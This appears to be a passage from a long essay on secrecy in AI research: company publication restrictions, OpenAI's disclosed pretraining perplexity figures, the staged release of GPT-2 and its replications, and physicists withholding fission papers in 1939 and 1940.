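Other commenters argued about how science advances. Millidge thought many people each contribute a little, so hiding results slows everyone down. Another replied that small groups sometimes produce a field's central idea, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, and others then work out its consequences. A sceptic thought engineers would soon have invented the practical applications of Shannon's work without him. Whoever was right about Shannon, secrecy delays a discovery much longer if nobody else is close to making it.

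Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from Millidge's view of science, arguing that if progress takes many people, a small group can do little with a dangerous idea it keeps to itself, but the whole field could turn it into a product. The commenter added that alignment research needs to catch up with capabilities research, so openness does harm if it speeds up capabilities more than alignment. Millidge thought openness would help alignment, the smaller field, more because capabilities researchers already shared their work freely and alignment researchers did not. By 2023, however, some of the largest developers had started to share less.

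### Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google's researchers published nearly 500 papers between 2019 and early 2023. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. According to the same report, cited in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Google would now release a paper only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products.

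This rule is hard to explain as a safety measure, because a dangerous training method is no safer to publish after Google has built it into a product. The delay lets Google profit from the method before its rivals can. It may also give safety researchers time to prepare, but only if somebody tells them about the method.

Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its rules again in 2025. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes a six-month embargo on papers the company considers strategic and stricter internal reviews. Six months might be long enough to launch a product or fix a security weakness. The word "strategic" suggests that competition was the main concern, although a strategic paper can also be dangerous.

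Anthropic has described a rule closer to Conjecture's. In a statement quoted on LessWrong, it said it considered no area of research automatically safe to publish, weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sent difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic had published much less about this procedure than Conjecture had about its own. Outsiders therefore don't know who conducts the review, how often it blocks publication, or whether a researcher can appeal.

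Anthropic also says little about how it builds its products. The newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or most details of the training data and methods. A company might withhold these details because it worries about accelerating AI or because it wants to keep its lead.

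### OpenAI and research on harm to the economy

OpenAI gave safety as a reason for secrecy as early as 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for some months because of concerns about misuse. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, said in 2023 that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. He expected AGI to be so powerful that releasing it to everyone would make no sense. By 2025 some of OpenAI's staff were complaining about limits on a very different kind of research.

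Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September of that year. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four people told Wired, on condition of anonymity, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

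Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also "build solutions", because it was responsible for putting AI into the world (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). That is reasonable to ask of a company. But an economist can measure how many jobs a technology destroys without knowing how to replace them, and people outside OpenAI might find a solution if they could read the figures.

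Neither Cunningham's message nor the anonymous accounts, as reported, identify a finished paper that OpenAI refused to release. Managers may have rejected papers, or they may have steered the team towards more favourable questions. Either way, the public would learn less about AI's effects, but only a rejection would leave a draft to compare later with what the company published.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, later complained that it had become "hard" to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding his team and that chief executive Sam Altman had once berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

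None of this research would help anyone build a weapon or train a model faster. A study of job losses could harm OpenAI by making customers, investors or politicians more hostile to it. Such a study is therefore an information hazard in Bostrom's broad sense, but not an exfohazard, because most of the people who would learn about the losses are those who stand to suffer them.

### The pretraining figures of November 2026

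In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures that AI companies usually guard closely. The figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They show how well OpenAI's successive models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

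To calculate log-perplexity, the evaluators take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverse the sign, and average the results. A lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

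Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that laboratories typically treat such data as trade secrets. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the essay announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force.

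The figures measure how well the models predict but don't show how OpenAI trained them, so nobody could rebuild the 0.76 model from its score. But Pachocki also told his rivals that better pretraining had been followed by sudden gains in mathematics and cybersecurity, and that he expected more at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. A developer could use that information to decide where to spend its money, and an organisation as strict as Conjecture might have kept it secret.

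Microsoft soon published a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data with permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and Google to release theirs. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, who argued that the figures could not be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI had released them. That does not follow, since Pachocki had just explained that OpenAI was accepting a disadvantage by doing so.

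Mowshowitz suggested another reason for Anthropic's silence. The company had recently sold shares to the public, and he wrote that securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December and might expose it to legal claims over a figure missing from its prospectus. If he was right, a company that wanted to publish for safety reasons might have had to wait because of something unrelated to safety or competition.

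### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Outsiders usually see only that a company has published nothing. They can learn more by comparing which findings it withholds, what it does with them, and whom it tells. The table shows what they might expect if a company had only one motive for withholding them.

| | Safety | Commercial advantage | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings it withholds | Methods that help misuse or advance capabilities | Anything that rivals could copy | Evidence that its products do harm |
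| Use in its own products | Little or none while the danger lasts | As soon as possible | Carries on selling the product |
| When it publishes | Once defences are ready or the secret is out | Once it has secured its lead | Late, or with favourable results alongside |
| Whom it tells in confidence | Safety researchers and officials, perhaps rivals | People bound by contract | As few people as possible |

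By these signs, Google's 2023 rule looks commercial, and what the anonymous sources described at OpenAI looks like an attempt to protect its reputation. Conjecture's written policy looks like a safety measure, particularly because it excluded reputational hazards and gave outsiders a vote. Even so, the company could have used a secret technique itself, since its list of presumed infohazards included revealing that it had "used/built/deployed" a known technique to train networks faster.

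Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold findings that would advance AI capabilities. One of Millidge's critics suggested that alignment researchers call exfohazards "trade secrets", so that engineers and officials who found the original term preposterous would take them seriously. The advice is practical because companies already know how to protect trade secrets. But if everyone followed it, outsiders would find it even harder to tell which secrets a company was keeping for the public's benefit.

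A disclosure that harms a company's interests is better evidence of its motives than a refusal to disclose. OpenAI's pretraining figures helped its competitors, and Pachocki published them to support a limit that would also apply to OpenAI. But the figures also showed rapid progress, which appeals to customers and investors. Publishing a study that showed ChatGPT had put people out of work would have been a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to disclose against its own interests.

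Companies could also make refusals easier to check by registering studies before anyone knows the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If an AI company registered 20 studies of its products' effects on employment and published the 12 with favourable results, readers would know to ask about the other eight. This would work for economics but not for training methods, where competitors might learn what to look for from a study's title alone. For those studies, someone outside the company would have to read a sample of the refusals in confidence.

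### What employees can do about a refusal

A researcher who thinks her employer is wrong to withhold a paper can argue, resign or leak it. Conjecture's policy gave her some ways to argue. Anyone could propose changing a project's level, staff could comment on the policy at any time, and the whole team reviewed it every quarter. The policy also promised that nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith, unless they had shared something particularly egregious. But if one colleague on the project refused to make it public, she had nobody to appeal to, because the trusted outsiders could vote on publication only after everyone on the project had agreed.

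A researcher who resigns may still not be free to talk about what she knows. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), described an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. An economist who resigned over a suppressed paper would have had to give up that money to explain why. OpenAI later released many former employees from these terms. One participant in a forum discussion had been in touch with about half a dozen of them, and all said they were free to speak.

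Employees who leak confidential information risk their jobs, even if they share it with safety experts rather than the press. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Democratic congressman Greg Casar suspected that the company was punishing whistleblowers and said he would demand an explanation.

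OpenAI did not disclose what the researchers had shared or with whom. They might have exposed a danger that the company was hiding, or passed on a method that could cause harm if it spread further. Under a confidentiality rule, both can be the same offence. This was true of Conjecture's rule, which prohibited sharing secret information with anyone not on the project's list and made no exception for regulators or safety organisations.

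An employer could let staff appeal to someone outside the company without making its secrets public. Conjecture's trusted outsiders could have heard such appeals if the policy had allowed a single dissatisfied employee to call on them. This would have required access to the disputed work, protection for the employee, and a promise from the company to accept the outsiders' decision. They could then have approved a harmless paper that one nervous colleague was blocking. At a company like OpenAI, similar reviewers could have told the economists whether their findings would harm anyone outside the company.

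## Voluntary restraint: GPT-2 and the guidance that followed

An employer can forbid its own staff to publish, but it can't stop outsiders who are able to build the same thing. OpenAI faced this limit in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 and released only a small version. No law, contract or conference rule stopped anyone with enough skill and computing power from training a full-size copy and putting it online, so OpenAI's plan depended on other researchers choosing to hold back too.

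### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a few lines, the model could continue them in the same style for several paragraphs, though users often needed several attempts to get a good result. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt described English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model wrote that a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz had come across their valley. The company worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts.

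Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain how the company hoped to learn about these risks. Larger models tend to write better, so OpenAI would release a small one, watch what people did with it, and use the findings to decide about the next. The delay would also give researchers time to develop defences and the public time to become warier of what it read. There were four steps (parameters are the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training):

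| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data, a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI first described this as a "staged release" in May. In February it had said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. A group that wanted to cooperate in March could not have known how long to wait, or whether the larger models would ever come out.

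*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and describes the discussions inside OpenAI. A senior member of the company recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on his laptop in an airport and being startled by how good it was. People had already told him not to release the model before the November 2018 US midterm elections. His longer-term reason for restraint was that he expected publication norms to matter much more in five years and thought the field would not be ready to change them unless it started early.

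Competition affected the timing, because OpenAI staff wanted to warn about the dangers before other laboratories released something similar. In January 2019, a blog post by Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model.

OpenAI was trying both to prevent misuse of GPT-2 and to get researchers used to delaying releases. The second aim could justify a delay even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but a false alarm might make people less likely to heed later warnings.

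In its February paper, the company described how it had built GPT-2, but it withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. This approach suits a model that comes in four sizes, because some can be released without the others. It does not suit the cheaper training method from the hypothetical case, because that idea fits in one sentence and cannot be released in part.

OpenAI had little control over the parts it released. It attached a standard open-source licence to the small model and added a request to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce this. An OpenAI employee told him the company had considered using licences to prevent misuse, but that nobody could practically enforce them against, for example, an authoritarian government.

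### Connor Leahy's decision to withhold

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who later ran Conjecture and enforced its secrecy rules, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 model and would release his copy unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing power from Google that he valued at about $43,000.

Leahy told Shevlane that he had distrusted authority and assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him, because OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and frightening, and he said it was "much cooler to do something scary".

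Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of GPT-2's authors. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than the blog post had, referring to Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still intended to release the model.

He then talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, an organisation whose work he admired. Shlegeris did not think the model itself would do much harm, but he worried that developers would one day build far more dangerous systems and would need time to make them safe. He thought those developers would be under less pressure to rush if the research community learned to respect delays now. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become the famous first case of someone breaking such a norm. He told Shevlane that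 the expectation for researchers at the time was "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

The argument about future norms persuaded Leahy after the argument about GPT-2's dangers had failed. But he already admired MIRI's work on building superintelligent AI safely. A researcher who considered such systems far-fetched would have had little reason to practise restraint in preparation for them.

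Leahy also gave up less than it first seemed by withholding his model, because it was poor. By the time he announced his decision, releasing it might well have brought him more embarrassment than fame. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, he published its perplexity on three standard tests, where a lower score means better predictions. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2 model, which anyone could already download.

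Leahy replied that his reasons did not depend on the model's quality. He believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them, and he was "very tempted" to try. Someone else might also save computing power by starting from his copy. He probably gave up more by leaving it unrepaired than by withholding it. Rowan Zellers, who had built a similar model, thought that Leahy could have got much better results with another month and more data.

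Leahy's case is good evidence that conversation can change a researcher's plans, but weaker evidence that a researcher will withhold a model that works. He had invited objections before acting, which is one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI would have had no chance to persuade him if he had just uploaded the files.

### Gokaslan and Cohen's decision to release

Two months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released a working copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported scores similar to OpenAI's on most tests. According to Shevlane, the copy was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 model but better than the second largest.

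The Brown team argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and they had shown that it was not. Neither student had worked on language models before, so they reasoned that an "overwhelming number" of other people could copy it too. They also thought large language models were the best available tool for detecting text from such models, so releasing one would help defenders, and they wanted other researchers to be able to build on their work.

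They estimated that training the model cost about $50,000. The whole project used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google because the students trained ten versions. The first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that somebody willing to wait more than a month could probably train the model for under $10,000.

They were right that a determined group with money could have replicated the model. But a spammer with neither the skill nor the $10,000 could not have, and he needed neither once the files were online. The argument about defenders supports giving the model to people who work on detection, but not releasing it to the public.

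Nobody seems to have put Shlegeris's argument to the Brown students. They emailed GPT-2's authors several times with technical questions but got no answer. They did not tell OpenAI's policy team that they planned to release their model. A conversation might not have changed their minds, since by August OpenAI itself had released a model half as large. Still, OpenAI had talked to Leahy within a day, and replying to the students' emails would have given it a chance to raise the argument with them.

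### Which laboratories went along

Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. He estimated that it took four to seven months before a malicious person could download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Of the following organisations, all but Salesforce followed OpenAI's lead at least in part:

| Organisation | What it did with its own model |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Promised to release nothing larger than OpenAI had |
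| AI21 | Followed OpenAI's schedule |
| NVIDIA | Released training code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but kept the weights |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Released the code and smaller versions of Grover in May 2019, and the largest in September |
| Salesforce | Released CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, in September 2019 |

Some of those who cooperated did not think GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 wrote that people overemphasised the risk of fake news but that it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a bigger model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from. The employee also expected OpenAI to release its own soon anyway. The senior member of OpenAI said NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. People can follow a norm out of courtesy or concern for their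 reputation even when they reject the reason for it, at least if doing so delays a release by only a few months.

Other commercial interests worked against OpenAI. Code for training a large model has to suit particular hardware, so a company that sells computing gains customers when researchers build well-known models on its machines. Google supplied computing for Grover, CTRL, Leahy's copy and the Brown students' copy. Gokaslan recalled that the Google team was happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly. NVIDIA had a similar incentive to publish its training code, since anyone who used it needed many NVIDIA chips. Yet in January 2020, researchers at Google withheld a chatbot model of their own, citing concerns about safety and bias.

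Shevlane thought companies were better placed than universities to follow a norm like this. Companies review papers before publication and can overrule their researchers, and some employ people to think about risk. Universities have much less control over what their staff publish. At ICML in 2020, nearly 500 organisations contributed papers, and 54% of the papers came only from academic institutions. OpenAI could telephone the policy teams of a few large companies, but it could hardly do the same with all of these organisations.

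OpenAI's limits on access also gave some researchers a reason to copy GPT-2. It chose four outside research groups to study the model, and most others had to wait for the public releases. When Zellers and his colleagues asked for access, OpenAI offered them a restricted demonstration of a smaller model, so they built Grover instead. They gave its largest version to researchers who emailed them, after Zellers had looked up their names on Google. The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself. Shevlane concluded that the limited access led directly to some of the replications that undermined the delay.

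### Needless caution or publicity

Many researchers thought GPT-2 was too ordinary to need special treatment. One mocked the idea that a small improvement in predicting Wikipedia text had made a model dangerous. Another found OpenAI's decision puzzling because the work was mainstream language research. Shevlane argued more generally that because AI advances through many small steps, it is hard to say which of them creates a new risk. But a small step can still matter. A spammer gains little from a model if he has to rewrite most of its output, and a slightly better model may save him that work.

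Others suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and some of them tried GPT-2 before other scientists could. The company was also moving away from being a non-profit and raising money from investors. Shevlane pointed out that a laboratory warning that it has created a dangerous new ability almost inevitably claims credit for it too. Outsiders would therefore have struggled to tell a sincere warning from an advertisement. One researcher thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but explained the decision badly.

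Zellers made nearly the opposite criticism. He thought the biggest danger was withholding the model from researchers, who would then have no defence ready when someone with bad intentions built a better model. His team had shown that a version of Grover could detect articles Grover had generated. A researcher at a large academic laboratory was unconvinced, and told Shevlane that wide access to early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons.

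Researchers also disagreed about whether a model's developer should be responsible for its misuse at all. Salesforce researchers estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while adapting BERT, a similar model, to a particular task cost about $3. They inferred that what happens after release matters most, and that nobody should expect the original laboratory to govern it. An OpenAI employee drew the opposite conclusion from the same contrast, arguing that because few organisations can afford to train such a model, the laboratory has real influence before release and gives up most of it by posting the weights online. The second argument is stronger while training remains expensive, but the laboratory's decision makes much less difference once many groups can afford to train the model.

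### What OpenAI found about misuse

OpenAI watched public websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the early discussion to press coverage, some of which OpenAI had encouraged by briefing journalists.

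This method was good at finding amateurs but not governments. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminal groups, and knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

The outside partners tested how people might misuse GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said in its final release post that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, though OpenAI had not caught anyone using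 the model for harm.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. If 10 out of 1,000 articles came from the model and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of those written by people, it would flag nine or ten of the model's articles and about 50 of the human ones, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI published the detector to help researchers, while admitting that it would also help people evade detection.

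The lack of visible misuse does not show whether the delay was worthwhile. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been useful enough to attract serious criminals. By November, holding back the full model kept very little from the public, because others had already released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway so that the community would have one complete example of a staged release.

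### Jack Clark's view five years later

By 2024 Clark was at Anthropic and had become more critical of what he and his colleagues had done. In *Import AI 375*, he wrote that every misuse they had predicted did happen, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than they had feared (Clark, 2024). The most disruptive use was the mass production of low-quality text to make money, which they had not listed.

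He thought they had gone wrong partly by imagining an "evil OpenAI", an adversary with the same skills and resources as themselves. There were few such organisations, and misuse became common only when products like ChatGPT made language models easy for anyone to use. He also wished they had run more experiments. A study comparing real and synthetic news had helped to base that part of the debate on evidence, but they had no similar study of impersonation.

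Clark suspected that the slow release had encouraged people to copy the model to prove OpenAI wrong, and that fewer would have done so if the company had published everything at once. Leahy's account supports this, since the mystery was part of what attracted him. But the Grover and Brown teams wanted a model to study, and Google wanted to promote its hardware. Giving more researchers access might have prevented some of the copying without a full public release.

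Clark's last objection was that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper as quickly as GPT-2 did. He put the price of training it at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave a lower figure of about $20 for a model of the same class. The falling price is a strong argument against expecting to keep such a model secret permanently, but OpenAI was seeking a delay of only months. If the price fell steadily at Clark's rate, it halved about every eight months, so copying GPT-2 cost roughly half as much by the end of the nine-month staged release.

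Clark also became more wary of enforced rules, such as licences for developing AI, because governments seldom give up powers. GPT-2 offers only indirect evidence of this, since OpenAI restrained itself voluntarily and could stop at any time. Clark still supported one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and monitor their effects on society.

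### From one release to general guidance

OpenAI had improvised its plan, and Solaiman and colleagues ended their report by calling for a more systematic approach. They wanted frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of publication, better arrangements for outside researchers to assess risks, and discussion between laboratories before publication. A laboratory that does not know what others are building has to guess how much time it will gain by withholding its work. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon others would build similar systems, and it later struggled to find out how far the replications had got.

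Much of the later work took place at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups. In March 2019 the partnership and OpenAI invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. The guests did not agree. A member of the partnership's staff told Shevlane in an interview that one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check. The partnership's project on publication norms began in June.

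Salesforce's release of CTRL was an early test of this approach. Its researchers consulted the partnership first, and Solaiman and colleagues cite the release as an example of a company trying out the process. But CTRL was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. A user could, for example, ask for text in the style of a conspiracy theory forum. Shevlane called its release the "final nail in the coffin" of OpenAI's delay. Salesforce had written at length about ethics and asked users not to promote violence or hate, but it still published everything, and it had not contacted OpenAI's policy team. When a norm requires authors only to think carefully, they will sometimes comply with it and still publish everything.

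Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Solaiman and colleagues thanked for comments on their work, argued for shared norms in an October 2019 essay for the website Lawfare, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. It appeared shortly before OpenAI released the largest model. That year's events partly support her position. Leahy, AI21 and Salesforce all cared about acting responsibly, but each had to work out what that meant during the argument over GPT-2. If a norm had already existed, OpenAI could have said in February how long it would wait and who could have access in the meantime, and others could have judged its conduct against the norm rather than their suspicions. A norm would have had less effect on Google's wish to promote its chips.

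In 2021, the Partnership on AI published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. The report asked individual researchers to disclose more in their papers, including the possible harmful consequences of their work. It asked research leaders to consider those consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who identified them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider them in peer review and to set up a separate process for assessing risky papers.

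The recommendation to praise people addresses the problem Leahy described, that researchers who delayed a release could expect ridicule. It also needs no enforcement. A manager who praises a student for finding a danger in her own method makes it easier for the next student to mention one. Outsiders cannot easily see whether managers do this, because it happens inside laboratories.

Changes at conferences are better documented. NeurIPS already required impact statements in 2020, so that requirement did not come from the partnership. But by 2026, both NeurIPS and ICML had separate ethics reviewers much like those the partnership recommended. Unlike the partnership, the conferences can enforce these practices.

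Authors now discuss harm more often than they act on it. In Happe and Cito's audit of papers on offensive AI agents, most authors mentioned dual-use risk, but few reported a concrete countermeasure or withheld their code for security reasons. These researchers were building tools for attacking computers, so they had at least as much reason for restraint as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

OpenAI used a staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. An employee told Shevlane that the company had worried about surveillance and had thought less about people using CLIP to steer image generators, a use that soon became popular. OpenAI took this into account in its later thinking about releases.

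## How physicists, cryptographers and virologists fared with each approach

In 1939, eighty years before GPT-2, physicists also tried to persuade one another to withhold their research on nuclear fission. They failed that year but largely succeeded in 1940. Governments later used both requests and laws to try to restrict cryptography research, a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and two papers on influenza.

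### Nuclear fission in 1939

In December 1938 scientists in Europe discovered that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, thought this might lead to a chain reaction and a bomb, and feared that Nazi Germany would build one. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold any result that showed whether a chain reaction was possible. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews.

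Szilard was unemployed and had no power to compel anyone to follow his plan. He proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who had made a discovery first, but that journals delay printing them until it was clearly safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" He thought a bomb unlikely and considered publication part of scientific morality. In March 1939, he agreed to accept a majority decision. Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and Fermi asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia group's papers. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. A group in Washington and two prominent British physicists promised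 to cooperate. John Tate also joined, and as editor of *Physical Review* he handled nearly every important American physics paper.

The plan still needed the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose group in Paris was doing the same experiments. Szilard had written to him in February, but the letter said only that a telegram might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a telegram, so the French published their first result. When a definite request arrived at the end of March, they replied that it was reasonable but came too late. They had read a news report that wrongly credited the Washington group with the same discovery. Szilard explained that the Washington result was harmless, but Joliot answered that he would publish anyway.

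Joliot believed in open science, and he thought a bomb was many years away if anyone could build one at all. He also needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. As far as he knew, the pact was the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and he could hardly believe everyone would keep to it. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, gives a simpler explanation, that Joliot apparently refused because one letter had been published before all the Americans had joined.

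The second French paper appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and official research began in both countries. The Columbia group stopped withholding its papers and let *Physical Review* print them. Joliot's refusal to delay publication had undone everyone else's restraint, as the unilateralist's curse predicts, although he had interests of his own as well as a mistaken estimate of the danger.

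### Nuclear fission in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American physicists continued. Szilard asked a government committee for help and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would sacrifice more by not publishing because they had yet to make their names. The committee did nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

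Szilard withheld a long paper and persuaded a few others to withhold theirs. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, held back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb in a paper he sent to Szilard. Szilard's reply implied that an official secrecy effort was under way, and Turner asked *Physical Review* to delay publication. Fermi lost his temper when asked to withhold one measurement, but George Pegram, the physicist who ran the Columbia group's affairs, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

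Private persuasion could not reach authors who saw no danger in their work. On 15 June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley that contained the first step of Turner's route. Neither had noticed the connection with fission. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun setting up a check that did not depend on the author's judgement. He chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. They agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed the papers around by post, released the harmless ones, and circulated the rest among a small group of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with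 their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Weart dates the plan to about the beginning of June, while Smyth puts Breit's proposal in April. Within weeks of the protests, American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

The editors joined the scheme voluntarily, and no government official took part. But for a physicist whose paper the committee held back, the scheme worked more like an enforced rule, because the editors could decline to print the paper and he had few other ways to reach his colleagues.

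The secrecy probably had some effect on the German project. German scientists mismeasured the value that Fermi had withheld and abandoned a material that would have worked in a reactor. Weart thinks publishing the correct value might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

But the halt in publication was itself a clue. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had published an important fission paper with Konstantin Petrzhak in *Physical Review* in 1940. According to the usual account, he looked through foreign journals in 1942 for responses to it and found that leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His letter was not the only warning, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the British project. Still, anyone could have noticed the gap. *Time* reported that *Physical Review* had gone from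 two issues a month to one because so much new research was secret.

During the war, the government's press code also asked newspapers not to report on atomic research. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains that newspapers followed the code voluntarily, although a scientist or soldier who gave them defence secrets could face prosecution. Physicists withheld papers for a few years, at a time when a delay of that length mattered. In 1946, according to APS News (2024), a statement called for the release of these papers on the grounds that much could now be disclosed safely.

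### Cryptography from 1977 to 1982

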